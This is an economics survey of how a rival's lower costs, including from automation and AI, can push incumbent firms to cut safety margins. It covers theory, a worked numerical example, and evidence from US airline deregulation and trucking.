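# Automation cost shocks and the erosion of safety margins at incumbent firms

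## Safety margins and how a rival's lower costs can reduce them

When one firm finds a much cheaper way to produce, its rivals must lower their own costs or lose money. Those costs include inspection, spare staff and backup equipment, which a firm can often cut for years before anything goes wrong. The question of how competition affects safety arises wherever mistakes at work can injure people, as in airlines, railways, power stations and factories, and lately in companies that hand work to artificial intelligence. Economists have good arguments both for and against expecting firms to make such cuts, and the evidence is mixed.

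### Terms

A *cost shock* is a sudden fall in some competitors' costs, or in the market price, that other firms did not choose and cannot quickly match. An *incumbent* is a firm already established in the market when the shock occurs. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) describes such a shock in France. Firms that bought robots became more productive and hired more people, but they grew at the expense of competitors whose costs had risen relative to theirs, and overall industry employment fell.

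A *safety margin* is what a firm keeps beyond the needs of a normal day so that errors do not become accidents. It can be extra spending, as when a bus company replaces brake pads that still have months of wear in them. It can be extra staff, as when a swimming pool keeps a second lifeguard on duty although one could watch the water on most afternoons. It can also be duplicate equipment, called redundancy, such as the extra cables on a lift that a single cable could hold. All of these look wasteful if judged only by a normal day's accounts.

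A *safety floor* is a legal minimum of safety effort that applies to all competitors, such as an inspection frequency or a staffing level. If the law requires two lifeguards, no pool can undercut its neighbours by employing one. A floor changes a firm's behaviour only if it is higher than what the firm would choose anyway. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, a study of American airlines, Rose (1990) made this point about federal air safety rules and added that compliance depends on its cost, the likelihood that inspectors will detect a violation, and the size of the penalty.

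### Four routes from a cost shock to a cut

The most obvious way a rival's lower costs can reduce safety margins is by leaving a firm short of cash. A firm that cannot easily borrow may put off even repairs that would pay for themselves. Safety practitioners consulted for *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) said that safety spending includes replacing worn parts, training, supervision, and procedures that keep a faulty machine out of use until it is repaired. Because the returns come slowly and serious accidents are infrequent, a manager can hardly prove to investors that the spending was worth it. The paper also matched American government records of workplace injuries from 2002 to 2009 with company accounts. Injury rates rose when firms lost cash and fell when they gained it, by roughly 8% to 12% for a change in cash flow of one standard deviation (a common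 measure of how widely firms differ).

Pressure from lenders can also reduce safety. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reported more injuries and illnesses among ordinary employees after companies broke the terms of their loans and creditors pressed them to cut costs. The shocks in these two studies came from taxes, credit markets, oil prices and lenders. The studies support a link from financial losses to reduced safety, but they don't show how often a rival's lower production costs have this effect.

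A firm with plenty of cash may still cut safety if it has little to lose. A firm cannot pay out more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent harm larger than its assets. Economists call this the *limited-liability problem*. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) describes a person with assets of $30,000 who might cause a loss of $100,000 and who will treat the accident as if it did $30,000 of harm.

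In Shavell's model, *x* is the cost of taking care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *l* is the loss if an accident happens. The socially optimal level of care minimises *x* + *p(x)l*. If injurers are liable for every accident they cause, a risk-neutral injurer whose assets *y* are less than *l* will instead minimise *x* + *p(x)y*. This injurer takes too little care, because extra care reduces its expected payments by less than it reduces the expected loss. Shavell proved that an injurer with few enough assets takes no care, and that above this point care rises with assets. The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where injurers pay only if they took less than the proper level of care. Some firms will then take proper care to avoid liability, even though their assets are smaller than the harm they could cause.

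In this model, care takes effort but does not reduce the injurer's wealth. *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) assumes instead that care costs money, and finds that a firm close to bankruptcy may take too little care or too much. It may take too much because some of the money it spends on precautions would otherwise have gone to victims. Theory therefore does not settle the direction, but *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) finds evidence for Shavell's prediction of too little care. It studies a United States Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies better protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. Toxic emissions from those subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because the firms invested less in pollution control, since output did not account for the rise.

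Competition can erode safety margins by reducing a firm's *going-concern value*, which is what its expected future profits are worth today. A ruinous accident destroys this value along with the firm's assets, so a firm that expects higher profits has more to lose. In *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000) model a bank that chooses each year between prudent loans and a gamble. The gamble pays the bank more if it succeeds and leaves depositors or their insurer with the loss if it fails. Failure also closes the bank, which forfeits its future profits. Competition shrinks those profits, and if they fall far enough, gambling becomes the more profitable choice. A firm that skips inspections takes a similar gamble, accepting a small chance of losing the business in return for a certain saving now.

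Hellmann and colleagues cited evidence from Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), which found a direct relationship in the United States between reforms that increased competition, falling going-concern values and the bank failures of the 1980s. In a later model, presented in *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, thinner margins bring a bank closer to failure, and it may respond by choosing safer loans, but the direct damage from thin margins still outweighs the added prudence.

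A rival can reduce an incumbent's safety margins before it enters the market, because going-concern value is a sum of future profits and news of future competition lowers it at once. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (1999), in *Franchise Value and the Dynamics of Financial Liberalization*, concluded that banks may start to gamble as soon as a government announces that it will open the market, and advised regulators to tighten their rules for a while before relaxing them. Firms outside banking also cut costs in anticipation of competition, as the American electricity company Northeast Utilities did at its nuclear stations in the 1990s.

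Companies have also cut staff on a large scale in anticipation of AI. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reports on a survey of executives. According to Tom's Hardware, more than 600 of the roughly 1,000 respondents in December 2025 had made layoffs because of what they expected AI to do. Fortune (2026) reported a similar gap in a survey of finance chiefs, whose companies saw potential in AI but had not seen matching financial results. Companies lose the dismissed staff whether or not AI meets their expectations. Where the layoffs included inspectors or people who covered for absent colleagues, they also reduced the safety margin.

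Finally, an incumbent can reduce its own safety margins by automating to catch up with a rival's lower costs. *Checking capacity* is the skilled human time available to verify work, including work done by machines. Much of this checking is done by people whose job titles don't mention it. A clerk who types invoices notices the one with an extra zero, and a machine operator hears a bearing begin to fail. If the firm automates the typing or the operating, it sees the payroll savings within a month but may not see the effects of losing these checks for years. Output may also grow while the number of people able to verify it shrinks.

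Firms can also lose their ability to check work by hiring fewer young people, because people usually learn to check a kind of work by doing it. S&P Global (2026) quoted an American employer in education and training who expected skills to disappear within a few years because companies were using AI where they would once have recruited a young person. This forecast comes from a business with fewer than ten staff, so it should carry little weight alone, but the mechanism is plausible.

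### Forces that work the other way

Accidents are expensive for firms. Cohn and Wardlaw estimated that one additional injury cost a company about $99,000 in market value, and that a firm whose injury rate was one standard deviation higher was worth about 6% less. They warned that the first figure rests on many assumptions, and badly managed companies may have both more injuries and lower value. Still, accidents have familiar costs: stopped production, poorer morale, higher insurance premiums, and the extra wages people demand for dangerous work. A firm with thin profits can ill afford a week's stoppage. Cohn and Wardlaw acknowledged that a threat to survival might even force a firm to run more efficiently and so more safely. They also noted that Filer and Golbe had found fewer safety violations at firms with more debt, but objected that the study had a small sample and counted violations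 instead of injuries.

Rose pointed out that customers, employees and insurers also have strong reasons to watch an airline's safety and to penalise neglect by paying lower fares, demanding higher wages or charging higher premiums. But an airline usually knows more about its maintenance than its passengers do, and a cut that outsiders cannot detect brings no penalty until something fails.

A lower market price can also reduce haste. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied American metal mines, whose revenues follow world metal prices. When prices rose, injury rates and breaches of safety rules rose substantially, because the ore lost to each hour spent on safety was worth more. Shocks that brought in cash without raising the value of production lowered injuries. A cost shock that pushes down the price should therefore leave the incumbent with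 less money for precautions but also less reason to rush. In these mines, the effect of haste was generally larger.

Finally, automation can improve safety directly by taking over dangerous tasks from workers. It can also make safety checks cheaper, and Cohn and Wardlaw thought the automated, real-time collection of production data was perhaps the biggest innovation in safety management for decades. The same technology may thus make the firm that adopts it safer while reducing the safety margin of a rival that cannot afford it.

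### A worked example

An invented firm shows how these forces can balance and then tip. All figures are in millions of dollars. The firm takes in 100 a year and spends 92, of which 6 goes on safety. It owns assets of 140. Its profit of 8 a year, discounted at 10%, gives a going-concern value of 80. (Discounting at 10% treats a steady yearly sum as worth ten times that sum today. Both the costs and the rate already allow for the ordinary risk of an accident.)

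The firm could cut its safety spending to 2 and save 4 a year. The cut would raise the yearly chance of an accident from 1% to 3%, and an accident would cause 300 of harm. That is more than the firm has, so the owners would lose all 140 of assets and 80 of future profits, or 220 in total. The added risk would therefore cost them at least 2% of 220, or 4.4 a year. The firm rejects the cut because this exceeds the saving of 4.

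Now a rival automates and the market price falls by 12%. The firm's revenue drops to 88 while its costs stay at 92, so it loses 4 a year and its going-concern value is gone. If the owners carry on, they have only the 140 of assets at stake, and the extra risk costs them 2% of that, or 2.8. The safety cut still saves 4, so the firm makes it. Expected harm rises by 2% of 300, or 6 a year, and the firm could not compensate victims for more than half of that.

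Cutting the safety margin becomes profitable well before the firm starts to lose money. This happens once assets and going-concern value together fall below 200, because 2% of 200 is 4, the amount the cut saves. For a firm with assets of 140, going-concern value must drop below 60, which means a yearly profit below 6. A price fall of just over 2% would have been enough. A firm with assets above 200 would keep its margin even if it expected no future profits.

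The example leaves out factors that could change its conclusion. Smaller accidents that stop production, or customers who notice the change, would add to the cost of cutting safety and might reverse the decision. A safety floor at 6 would remove the choice, and the firm would have to find its saving elsewhere or leave the market. Compulsory insurance for the full 300 would make the firm face the whole cost of the extra risk if the insurer can observe how much care the firm takes (Shavell, 2005, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*).

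### Drift without a decision

The invented firm makes a single choice based on one calculation, but real margins may also disappear without anyone choosing to give them up. Rasmussen (1997) explained how in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, drawing on decades of research into industrial risk at a Danish laboratory. He pictured an organisation's work as moving about in a space bounded by bankruptcy, a workload that staff cannot bear, and an accident. People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of gas molecules. Managers press for lower costs, which pushes the work away from bankruptcy, and staff look for the least effort, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures push the work towards the limit of safe operation.

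Rasmussen argued that the several layers of defence in hazardous industries hide movement toward unsafe operation. If a crew skips one check, the other defences hold and nothing happens, so the shortcut becomes normal practice. Meanwhile, another department under the same pressure has dropped a check of its own, and neither knows how much it now depends on the other.

Rasmussen's main illustration was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. He traced the disaster to the ship's stability, excess passengers, overloaded trucks, a berth that required a changed docking procedure, the crew's working patterns and the pressure of the timetable. People in separate parts of the business had each tried to run their own part economically, and none could see the whole. By then an ordinary slip was enough to cause the accident, and Rasmussen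 thought that if that slip had not happened, another would very likely have caused it later.

Safety campaigns counter the drift, but in his view they work only while they continue. He also doubted that simply adding margin would help much. Drivers with better brakes tend to drive harder and use up the extra margin, and wide margins are likely to decay unpredictably under pressure. He preferred to show people where the limit lies and let them practise working near it. His doubts also apply to safety floors, since a rule that protects one layer of defence leaves the others free to erode.

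The model fits the accidents from which Rasmussen drew it, including Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. Because all of them ended in disaster, they cannot show how many organisations came under similar pressure and stopped in time. Chernobyl is also an awkward case for a theory of competition, because the plant belonged to the Soviet state and had no commercial rivals. This suggests that pressure for output alone can erode safety margins.

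### Judging safety when accidents are rare

It can take years for accident counts to show that firms have cut their safety margins. Ten firms like the invented one, observed for five years, provide fifty firm-years of data. If all ten keep their margins, each has a 1% chance of an accident per year, and the chance of seeing no accidents is 0.99^50, or about 61%. If all ten cut their margins, the annual risk triples to 3%, but the chance of seeing no accidents is still about 22%.

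| Accidents among ten firms in five years | Probability with the margin | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 22% |
| One | 31% | 34% |
| Two or more | 9% | 44% |

A single accident is almost equally likely whether or not the firms have cut their safety margins, so an observer can infer almost nothing from one. A record without accidents is only weak evidence that the firms have kept their margins.

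In Rose's sample of large American airlines, there were about three accidents per million departures between 1980 and 1986, and a typical airline had a fatal accident about once in six years. Earlier researchers had found little connection between airlines' finances and their accidents, but Rose noted that their tests had little power to find one because accidents were so rare and the samples so small. Their results therefore don't establish that finances had no effect on safety.

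One remedy is to use an early-warning measure that changes before accident rates do, such as overdue maintenance, defect rates or staff turnover. Rose used incidents, dangerous events that stop short of death, serious injury or major damage to the aircraft. There were 87 per million departures, nearly thirty times the number of accidents, but incident counts are less reliable. Deciding what counts as an incident takes some judgement, and a careful airline may report more of its incidents than a careless one and so look worse. Many incidents also involve mistakes by air traffic controllers, which reveal little about the airline.

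The other difficulty is knowing what would have happened without the shock. A *comparison-group study*, which economists call difference-in-differences, compares the change at affected firms with the change at similar unaffected firms over the same period. Suppose injuries per hundred workers rise from 4 to 5 at the affected firms and from 4 to 4.5 at the others. The estimated effect of the shock is the difference between the two increases, 0.5. This estimate is correct only if injury rates in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the shock. Researchers cannot observe that, but they can check whether the rates moved in parallel before the shock.

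Cohn and Wardlaw ran three such comparisons:

- A law of 2004 briefly let American companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Injury rates fell at workplaces whose owners had such profits.
- Credit markets froze in 2007. Injury rates rose where the owner had a lot of debt falling due just then.
- Oil prices climbed steeply until 2008 and then collapsed. At the non-oil workplaces of companies that also produced oil, injury rates fell as the price rose.

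In all three tests, the researchers paired each affected workplace with a similar unaffected one. The tax test is the most convincing because its pairs had followed almost identical paths before 2004. In the credit test, the two groups had been moving differently before the crisis. Cohn and Wardlaw matched them again on one characteristic at a time, and the result always kept its direction but lost statistical significance once. The oil test covered only 150 affected workplaces at 19 firms. The agreement between the tests is stronger evidence than any one of them, because the three shocks were largely unrelated and hit different firms.

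Comparing affected firms with similar unaffected ones is harder for a cost shock than for a tax change, because a lower price reaches every seller in the market at once. The unaffected firms are in other industries or are the automated rivals that caused the shock, and neither group is a good comparison for a struggling incumbent. The most informative episodes are ones where the shock or a safety rule affected some firms earlier or more severely than others.

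## Airlines after deregulation in 1978

In October 1978 Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act, which exposed America's established airlines to price competition. For forty years a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, had decided which airlines could fly each route and what fares they could charge. According to Kansas State University's *Major Provisions of the Airline Deregulation Act*, a new airline no longer had to show that the public needed its service, only that it was fit, willing and able to provide it. An existing airline could add one route a year without the Board's review. Control of fares ended in stages, and the Board closed in 1985. McKenzie, an economist who favoured deregulation, wrote in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* (1991) that some older airlines had never needed to watch their costs closely and could not compete.

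The Act left safety regulation in place. Its official text, *Public Law 95-504* (1978), required the Board to treat safety as the highest priority in air commerce. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to certify airlines, pilots and aircraft and inspect their work, so airlines still had to meet minimum safety standards. Competition could still reduce safety if airlines that had exceeded those standards gave up their extra margin, or if the FAA failed to enforce the standards.

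Safety enforcement weakened after deregulation. Savage (1999) recounts in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* that the number of large jet airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985 while the FAA's staff shrank. Over the same period, the number of inspectors per airline fell from four to 1.5. The agency later admitted that it had left most routine inspections undone because it was certifying new airlines. It did not begin large safety audits until 1984, and these led to heavy fines for well-known airlines.

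### What critics expected

By the mid-1980s many critics thought cheap fares were causing deaths. John Nance, a former airline pilot, wrote in his 1986 book *Blind Trust* that "the true cost may be paid in passenger lives", as quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *What Deregulation Has Meant for Airline Safety*. Critics expected established airlines to skimp on maintenance and new ones to lack experience. They also worried about passengers in small towns, where commuter airlines were replacing jet service with small propeller planes.

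Pilots shared some of these fears. In a 1986 survey by their union, which Savage describes, half thought deregulation had greatly affected safety. One in ten said their airline frequently pressed them to fly with more equipment out of order than the rules allowed, and another 40% said it sometimes did. The union had its own reasons to dislike deregulation, but Savage and a colleague found that pilots at loss-making airlines were more likely than others to report worse maintenance, which general hostility to the Act would not explain.

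### The industry's accident record

The accident figures did not support the critics' main prediction. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, fitted a trend to the accident rates of large airlines from 1955 to 1977 and extended it to 1990. The actual rates stayed close to the trend, though they were slightly above it in the last four years. Airlines had 54% fewer accidents per million flights in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before.

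Cost-cutting might still have shown up in the causes of accidents. In *Deregulation's Impact On Airline Safety*, Oster and Zorn (1987) assigned one main cause to each accident on domestic scheduled flights. At the established airlines, accidents caused by equipment failure fell from 1.49 per million departures in 1970–78 to 0.43 in 1979–85, and those caused by pilot error fell from 0.54 to 0.21. If airlines had cut maintenance and training to dangerous levels, these two causes should at least have accounted for a larger share of accidents, but equipment failure fell fastest of all the major causes. Better aircraft could still have hidden some loss of care.

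With ten more years of data, Savage found a less encouraging pattern. He drew a trend through the 1960–78 data and extended it to 1996. Deaths per passenger mile kept falling along the trend until a run of bad crashes in the mid-1990s, but the accident rate levelled off around 1980 and ended far above its trend. The two measures could diverge because trips had become longer and most accidents happen near take-off or landing. Savage attributed the levelling-off to technology, since airlines were still flying the same Boeing 727s and DC-9s, and thought it a stretch to blame deregulation. A formal test found no break in the trend after 1978.

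Neither trend line can establish whether deregulation affected safety. In the years before 1978, airlines replaced propeller aircraft with jets, a gain they could make only once. The Act also reached every large American airline at about the same time, so researchers had no unaffected domestic group for comparison. A single later disaster cannot settle the question either, even the January 2025 collision of a regional jet and a military helicopter near Washington, which killed 67 people and which Insurance Journal (2025) called the deadliest major commercial accident in the United States in decades.

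### Low profits and later accidents

The link between money and safety shows more clearly when researchers compare airlines with one another. In her 1990 study Rose followed 35 large passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986, using a model for counts of rare events:

expected accidents = departures × exp(*b*₀ + *b*₁ × last year's operating margin + other factors)

The operating margin is the share of revenue left after operating expenses. Rose used the previous year's margin because accidents reduce profits, so using the same year's margin would confuse cause and effect. Rose also accounted for average flight length, the airline's accumulated experience, international flying, operations in Alaska and differences between years.

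She estimated *b*₁ at −0.97. A one-standard-deviation increase in the margin (7.6 percentage points) was therefore associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures. The estimate is not very precise and is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

The link between profits and safety became stronger and more precisely estimated when Rose compared each airline only with its own average over the years. Lasting differences in management, which could make some airlines both more profitable and safer, therefore do not explain the link. This makes a causal effect of profits on safety more likely, although a temporary upheaval at an airline could still damage both.

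The link between profit margins and safety was concentrated among smaller airlines. Rose classed 15 airlines as small, with under 75,000 departures a year, and six as large, with over 225,000. In the accident data, the effect was strongest for small airlines and absent for large ones, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish a difference. The pattern was clearer in incident reports from 26 airlines in 1981–86, where each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines and 2% to 3% fewer at medium-sized ones. At large airlines, reports rose with profits. If struggling airlines conceal incidents, the true effect at the smaller firms is larger than these estimates.

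Rose suggested that large airlines can borrow more easily or draw on reserves, so a bad year need not delay repairs. The FAA may also watch them more closely, and their many flights make a poor safety record visible sooner, which leaves small airlines more freedom to vary their safety spending. Her "small" airlines were still big by industry standards because she had no reliable accounts for commuter airlines, where the link between finances and safety might be even stronger.

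Savage objected that three-quarters of Rose's data came from before deregulation, when richer airlines may have bought safer jets sooner. Rose had split her data into ten-year periods before and after the Act. Higher profits went with fewer accidents in both periods, but the uncertainty doubled and neither result was conclusive. The evidence on accidents under competition is therefore thin, and the case for the 1980s depends mostly on incidents.

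Savage was also puzzled that no passenger died in 1980 or 1986, even though several large airlines were in deep financial trouble in the early 1980s. He suggested that the country may have been lucky. Alternatively, a failing airline may stay safe for a while because it still has the experienced pilots, well-kept aircraft and stocks of parts it acquired in better years. In that case, cuts would lead to accidents only after a delay, and some airlines would close before then.

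Passengers and investors gave airlines only a modest incentive to maintain their safety margins. Rose reviewed a study of 74 fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985, which found that an airline's shares fell about 1.3% on the first trading day after an accident with passengers aboard. Passengers hardly reacted to accidents before deregulation, but afterward an airline lost perhaps 10% to 15% of one month's traffic. That estimate comes from only 13 accidents and is barely distinguishable from zero. If the change is real, competition may have strengthened the incentive by giving frightened passengers other airlines to choose from.

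### Longer intervals between engine overhauls

Airlines' safety margins in engine maintenance shrank after deregulation, but this did not necessarily mean more danger. Kennet (1993), in *Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance?*, studied engine histories from the manufacturer Pratt & Whitney. An early version of the study covered 42 engines at seven airlines. He found that airlines ran engines significantly longer between major overhauls after deregulation, even after he controlled for other influences on the interval, but in-flight engine shutdowns did not become more frequent.

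Kennet concluded that competition had led airlines to time their overhauls better, and perhaps to do better work at each one. His later analysis, *A structural model of aircraft engine maintenance* (1994), supports this. It models an airline that weighs the cost of an overhaul against the risk of running the engine longer. The model fitted the airlines' behaviour after deregulation but not before. One possible reason is that protected airlines had overhauled engines more often than the risk justified, because the Board's fares covered the expense.

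Engine shutdowns are a useful early-warning measure, but they are rare, and a sample of 42 engines is too small to detect a small increase. They also don't measure training or crew fatigue. Kennet's result is good evidence against a large decline in engine care, and a reason not to treat every longer maintenance interval as an erosion of safety margins.

### New airlines

In *Airline Safety*, Barnett and Higgins (1989) found that passengers on airlines that began jet service after deregulation faced twelve times the risk of death of passengers on the established trunk airlines, the big national carriers. They measured the risk that a passenger would die on a randomly chosen flight, weighting each fatal accident by the proportion of passengers killed. On the trunk airlines, this risk was about one in 11 million in 1977–86, a quarter of its level in the early 1970s. They concluded that the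 newcomers had cut recent progress in domestic jet safety by nearly half.

The finding rests on very few events. McKenzie pointed out that the 19 newcomers had only three fatal accidents between them. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average from below one to almost nine, so the true multiple could lie between roughly 2.5 and 35, though even 2.5 would be bad. McKenzie also argued that regulators would probably have let in some new airlines without the Act, so not all of those deaths can be attributed to deregulation.

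Researchers who counted all accidents, fatal or not, generally found that newcomers did no worse than established airlines. Rose cites one study of 25 new entrants in 1982–85 that found no significant difference in accident rates, and another that put the newcomers' rate at about half that of established airlines. Experience may explain the disagreement. In Rose's own data, more experienced airlines had fewer fatal accidents but about the same number of accidents overall. Newcomers may have had ordinary numbers of mishaps and handled the dangerous ones less well, but three crashes are too few to establish that.

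Savage found that a later group of new jet airlines had 7.6 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures in 1991–95, compared with 5.1 at established airlines. Pilots at the new airlines deviated from their instructions less often, however. A DC-9 flown by ValuJet, one of the new airlines, crashed near Miami in 1996 after an in-flight fire. The government then suspended ValuJet's operations, and the crash exposed gaps in the FAA's oversight.

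### Why the average could improve while weak airlines became riskier

These results are consistent because the financial effect was small compared with the general improvement in safety, and because the weakest airlines flew a small share of flights. In Rose's data, the accident rate fell by about 7% a year for reasons common to all airlines. An airline whose margin dropped by one standard deviation therefore lost roughly one year of that improvement, but was still safer than a healthy airline had been a few years earlier.

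Rose reports Barnett and Higgins's estimates of the risk of death per domestic jet flight. In 1979–86 it was 1 in 870,000 at new airlines and 1 in 11.8 million at established ones. The risk across all airlines was 1 in 7.4 million, down from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78. These figures imply that new airlines flew about 5% of flights. Their flights raised the industry's risk to some 60% above that of the established airlines, but it was still only a third of its earlier level.

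Savage roughly estimated that deregulation caused 9 to 12 extra deaths a year, of which he attributed 1.3 to new airlines, 2.5 to financial distress and 5 to 8 to the replacement of jets by commuter aircraft. He also estimated that lower fares prevented 200 to 300 road deaths a year by drawing people out of their cars. The road estimate depends on how many passengers would otherwise have driven, but it would have to be too high by a factor of twenty for the extra air deaths to outnumber the road deaths avoided. The net saving comes from the much greater danger of driving, so it does not show that airlines kept their safety margins.

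### Commuter airlines and the rules of 1978

Commuter airlines had a far worse safety record than jet airlines in the 1970s, and in 1978 the FAA raised their minimum safety standards. According to Oster and Zorn, it required more thorough maintenance, better training, and pilot qualifications like those at the jet airlines. Passenger deaths then fell by half, but very unevenly.

| Commuter airlines, by size | Deaths per million boardings, 1970–78 | Deaths per million boardings, 1979–85 | Change |
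|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty largest | 0.69 | 0.67 | −3% |
| Next thirty | 3.27 | 1.21 | −63% |
| All others | 13.32 | 4.08 | −69% |
| Whole industry | 2.65 | 1.27 | −52% |

Oster and Zorn attributed the pattern to the FAA's new rules. The twenty largest airlines probably already met most of the requirements, so little changed for them, while smaller airlines had to improve. The causes of death also fit this explanation. The FAA had aimed its rules at equipment failure and pilot error, and deaths from equipment failure fell from 1.07 to 0.35 per million boardings, while those from pilot error fell from 0.46 to 0.05.

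Savage attributed most of the improvement in commuter safety to newer aircraft. In 1978 about three-quarters of the commuter fleet had piston engines, which have many more moving parts than turboprops and are harder to maintain. By 1994 about 70% had turboprops. Deregulation contributed to this change because the growth in commuter traffic required larger aircraft, so in this case competition probably made flying safer.

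Many of the 1978 rules did not apply to aircraft with nine or fewer seats, which were common at the smallest airlines. Those airlines still had the largest fall in deaths, so the rules cannot fully explain it. In Savage's figures, the death rate kept falling, from about 1.15 per million boardings in 1980–84 to 0.62 in 1990–96. The FAA did not extend the stricter large-airline rules to most commuter flights until 1997, so changes in aircraft probably account for much of this later fall.

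Other evidence favours the rules, or at least better practice. In 1970–80, commuter airlines in a network run by Allegheny, a jet airline, matched the jet airlines' safety record, while the rest of the commuter industry was far behind. Rose thought it unlikely that routes and aircraft alone explained this. After 1978, equipment failure killed ten times as many passengers per boarding at the smallest airlines as at the twenty largest. Many of the smallest airlines' aircraft remained exempt, though piston engines could account for part of the gap.

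The floor and the aircraft probably both mattered, with the floor mattering more in the first years and among middle-sized airlines. No one has measured how much each contributed. The twenty largest airlines are an imperfect comparison group because they may already have had better aircraft as well as better practices.

### Accidents near the profit target

Madsen (2013), in *Perils and profits*, found instead that accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to a target based on its own recent past. He studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, a period with 915 accidents. For every 10% by which an airline missed or beat its target, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7%, according to *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, published by his university's BYU News. He found the same pattern in 5,829 incidents.

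Madsen argues that people take more risks, often without noticing, when a goal is just within reach. An airline far above its target has no need to take them, and one far below cannot reach it by hurrying a departure or postponing a repair. He told the student newspaper that the effects were "statistically meaningful, but still very small" (*BYU study finds link between airline profitability and risk*, The Daily Universe, 2012).

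Madsen's result agrees with Rose's for airlines above their targets, where more profit goes with fewer accidents. The two conflict for airlines below target, because Rose's model assumes that risk keeps rising as profits fall, while Madsen found that it falls again. Rose fitted a single slope through all her airlines, so she could not have detected a peak in the middle. If most of her observations lay above the airlines' targets, a peak would have looked like a steady decline in risk as profits rose. The studies also cover different periods, and most of Rose's data come from years when the Board protected fares.

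*How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*, an INSEAD Knowledge article, summarises a study in *Organization Science* of how airlines responded to accidents that destroyed an aircraft. Among airlines with good safety records, the less profitable increased their sales of aircraft by 55% and the more profitable by 29%. Managers of a struggling airline may fear that another accident would put it out of business. The researchers accept that safety tends to decline when margins are low, and suggest that senior managers may buy safer aircraft partly to make up for cost-cutting elsewhere. A weak airline could thus take more care over large, visible decisions while becoming less careful in its daily work.

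Madsen's result also implies that the most dangerous period might come some time after a cost shock, when the airline appears to be recovering. A severe shock would leave the airline far below its target, where he found fewer accidents. As poor years became normal, the target would fall until the airline was just short of it again. No one has tested this directly.

### Fuel prices

A rise in fuel prices squeezes an airline's profits much as an automation cost shock does, although it also raises rivals' costs. Stamolampros (2022) analyzed monthly records of 1,628 accidents and serious incidents at American airlines from 1990 to 2014 in *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*. A 10% increase in the price of jet fuel was followed three months later by 8% to 9% more of these events, or about one extra every two months. Higher interest rates and a more volatile stock market also preceded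 increases in accidents and serious incidents.

He then asked whether the link came from managers' decisions or employees' stress. He measured managers' decisions by breaches of workplace safety law per government inspection, and stress by employees' Glassdoor ratings of their airlines. Breaches rose after fuel prices did and predicted accidents, while employee ratings did not predict accidents. This points to managers' decisions, but the breaches concern worker safety and may not reflect how well airlines looked after their aircraft, and the ratings covered only the years from 2008.

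The fuel result is fragile because it appears only with a three-month delay, while the results for interest rates and the stock market also hold at other delays. It is also surprisingly large. Fuel makes up 20% to 30% of an airline's costs, so a 10% rise in fuel prices takes two or three percentage points off the margin if the airline cannot raise fares. On Rose's estimate for the average airline, that would mean only 2% to 3% more accidents. Either fuel prices affect safety through something besides profit, such as smaller fuel reserves on each flight, or the true effect is smaller than 8%. Stamolampros also found that accidents tended to be fewer in months when a few airlines dominated the market more, but the link was not statistically significant.

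## Trucking after 1980 and minimum pay for drivers

American trucking opened to competition two years after the airlines, and the safety margins most at risk were drivers' rest and experience. From 1935 the federal Interstate Commerce Commission regulated freight rates and licensed carriers route by route. It began to relax these controls in the late 1970s, and the Motor Carrier Act of 1980 made the change law, so companies could easily enter the business and set their own prices. There were about 18,000 carriers in 1980, and roughly 19,000 more had entered by 1986, according to Faulkiner and Belzer's *Returns to compensation in trucking* (2019).

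Most of the newcomers carried full truckloads, which go straight from sender to receiver and need no sorting terminals. The older companies kept the smaller shipments. Freight rates fell, and the Teamsters union struggled to organise thousands of small firms. Drivers' earnings dropped 30% between 1977 and 1995, according to one of the studies collected in *Evidence that truck driver remuneration is linked to safety outcomes* (Mooren, Williamson and Grzebieta, 2015). The recessions of 1979–82 probably caused some of the early decline.

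### How lower freight rates became longer hours

Long-distance drivers usually earn by the mile and get little or nothing for waiting, loading and unloading. In *The Economics of Safety*, his testimony to Congress, Belzer (2012) cited surveys in which this unpaid time took up about a quarter of the average driver's day. He argued that drivers with bills to pay aim for a certain weekly income, so they work longer when the rate per mile falls.

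Suppose a driver needs $900 a week and averages 50 miles an hour. At 40 cents a mile, that takes 2,250 miles, or 45 hours of driving. If a quarter of the driver's working hours are unpaid, the work week comes to 60 hours, the legal limit. At 30 cents a mile, the driver needs 60 hours of driving and works 80 hours in all. Belzer added that these extra hours increase the supply of driving, which pushes rates down further.

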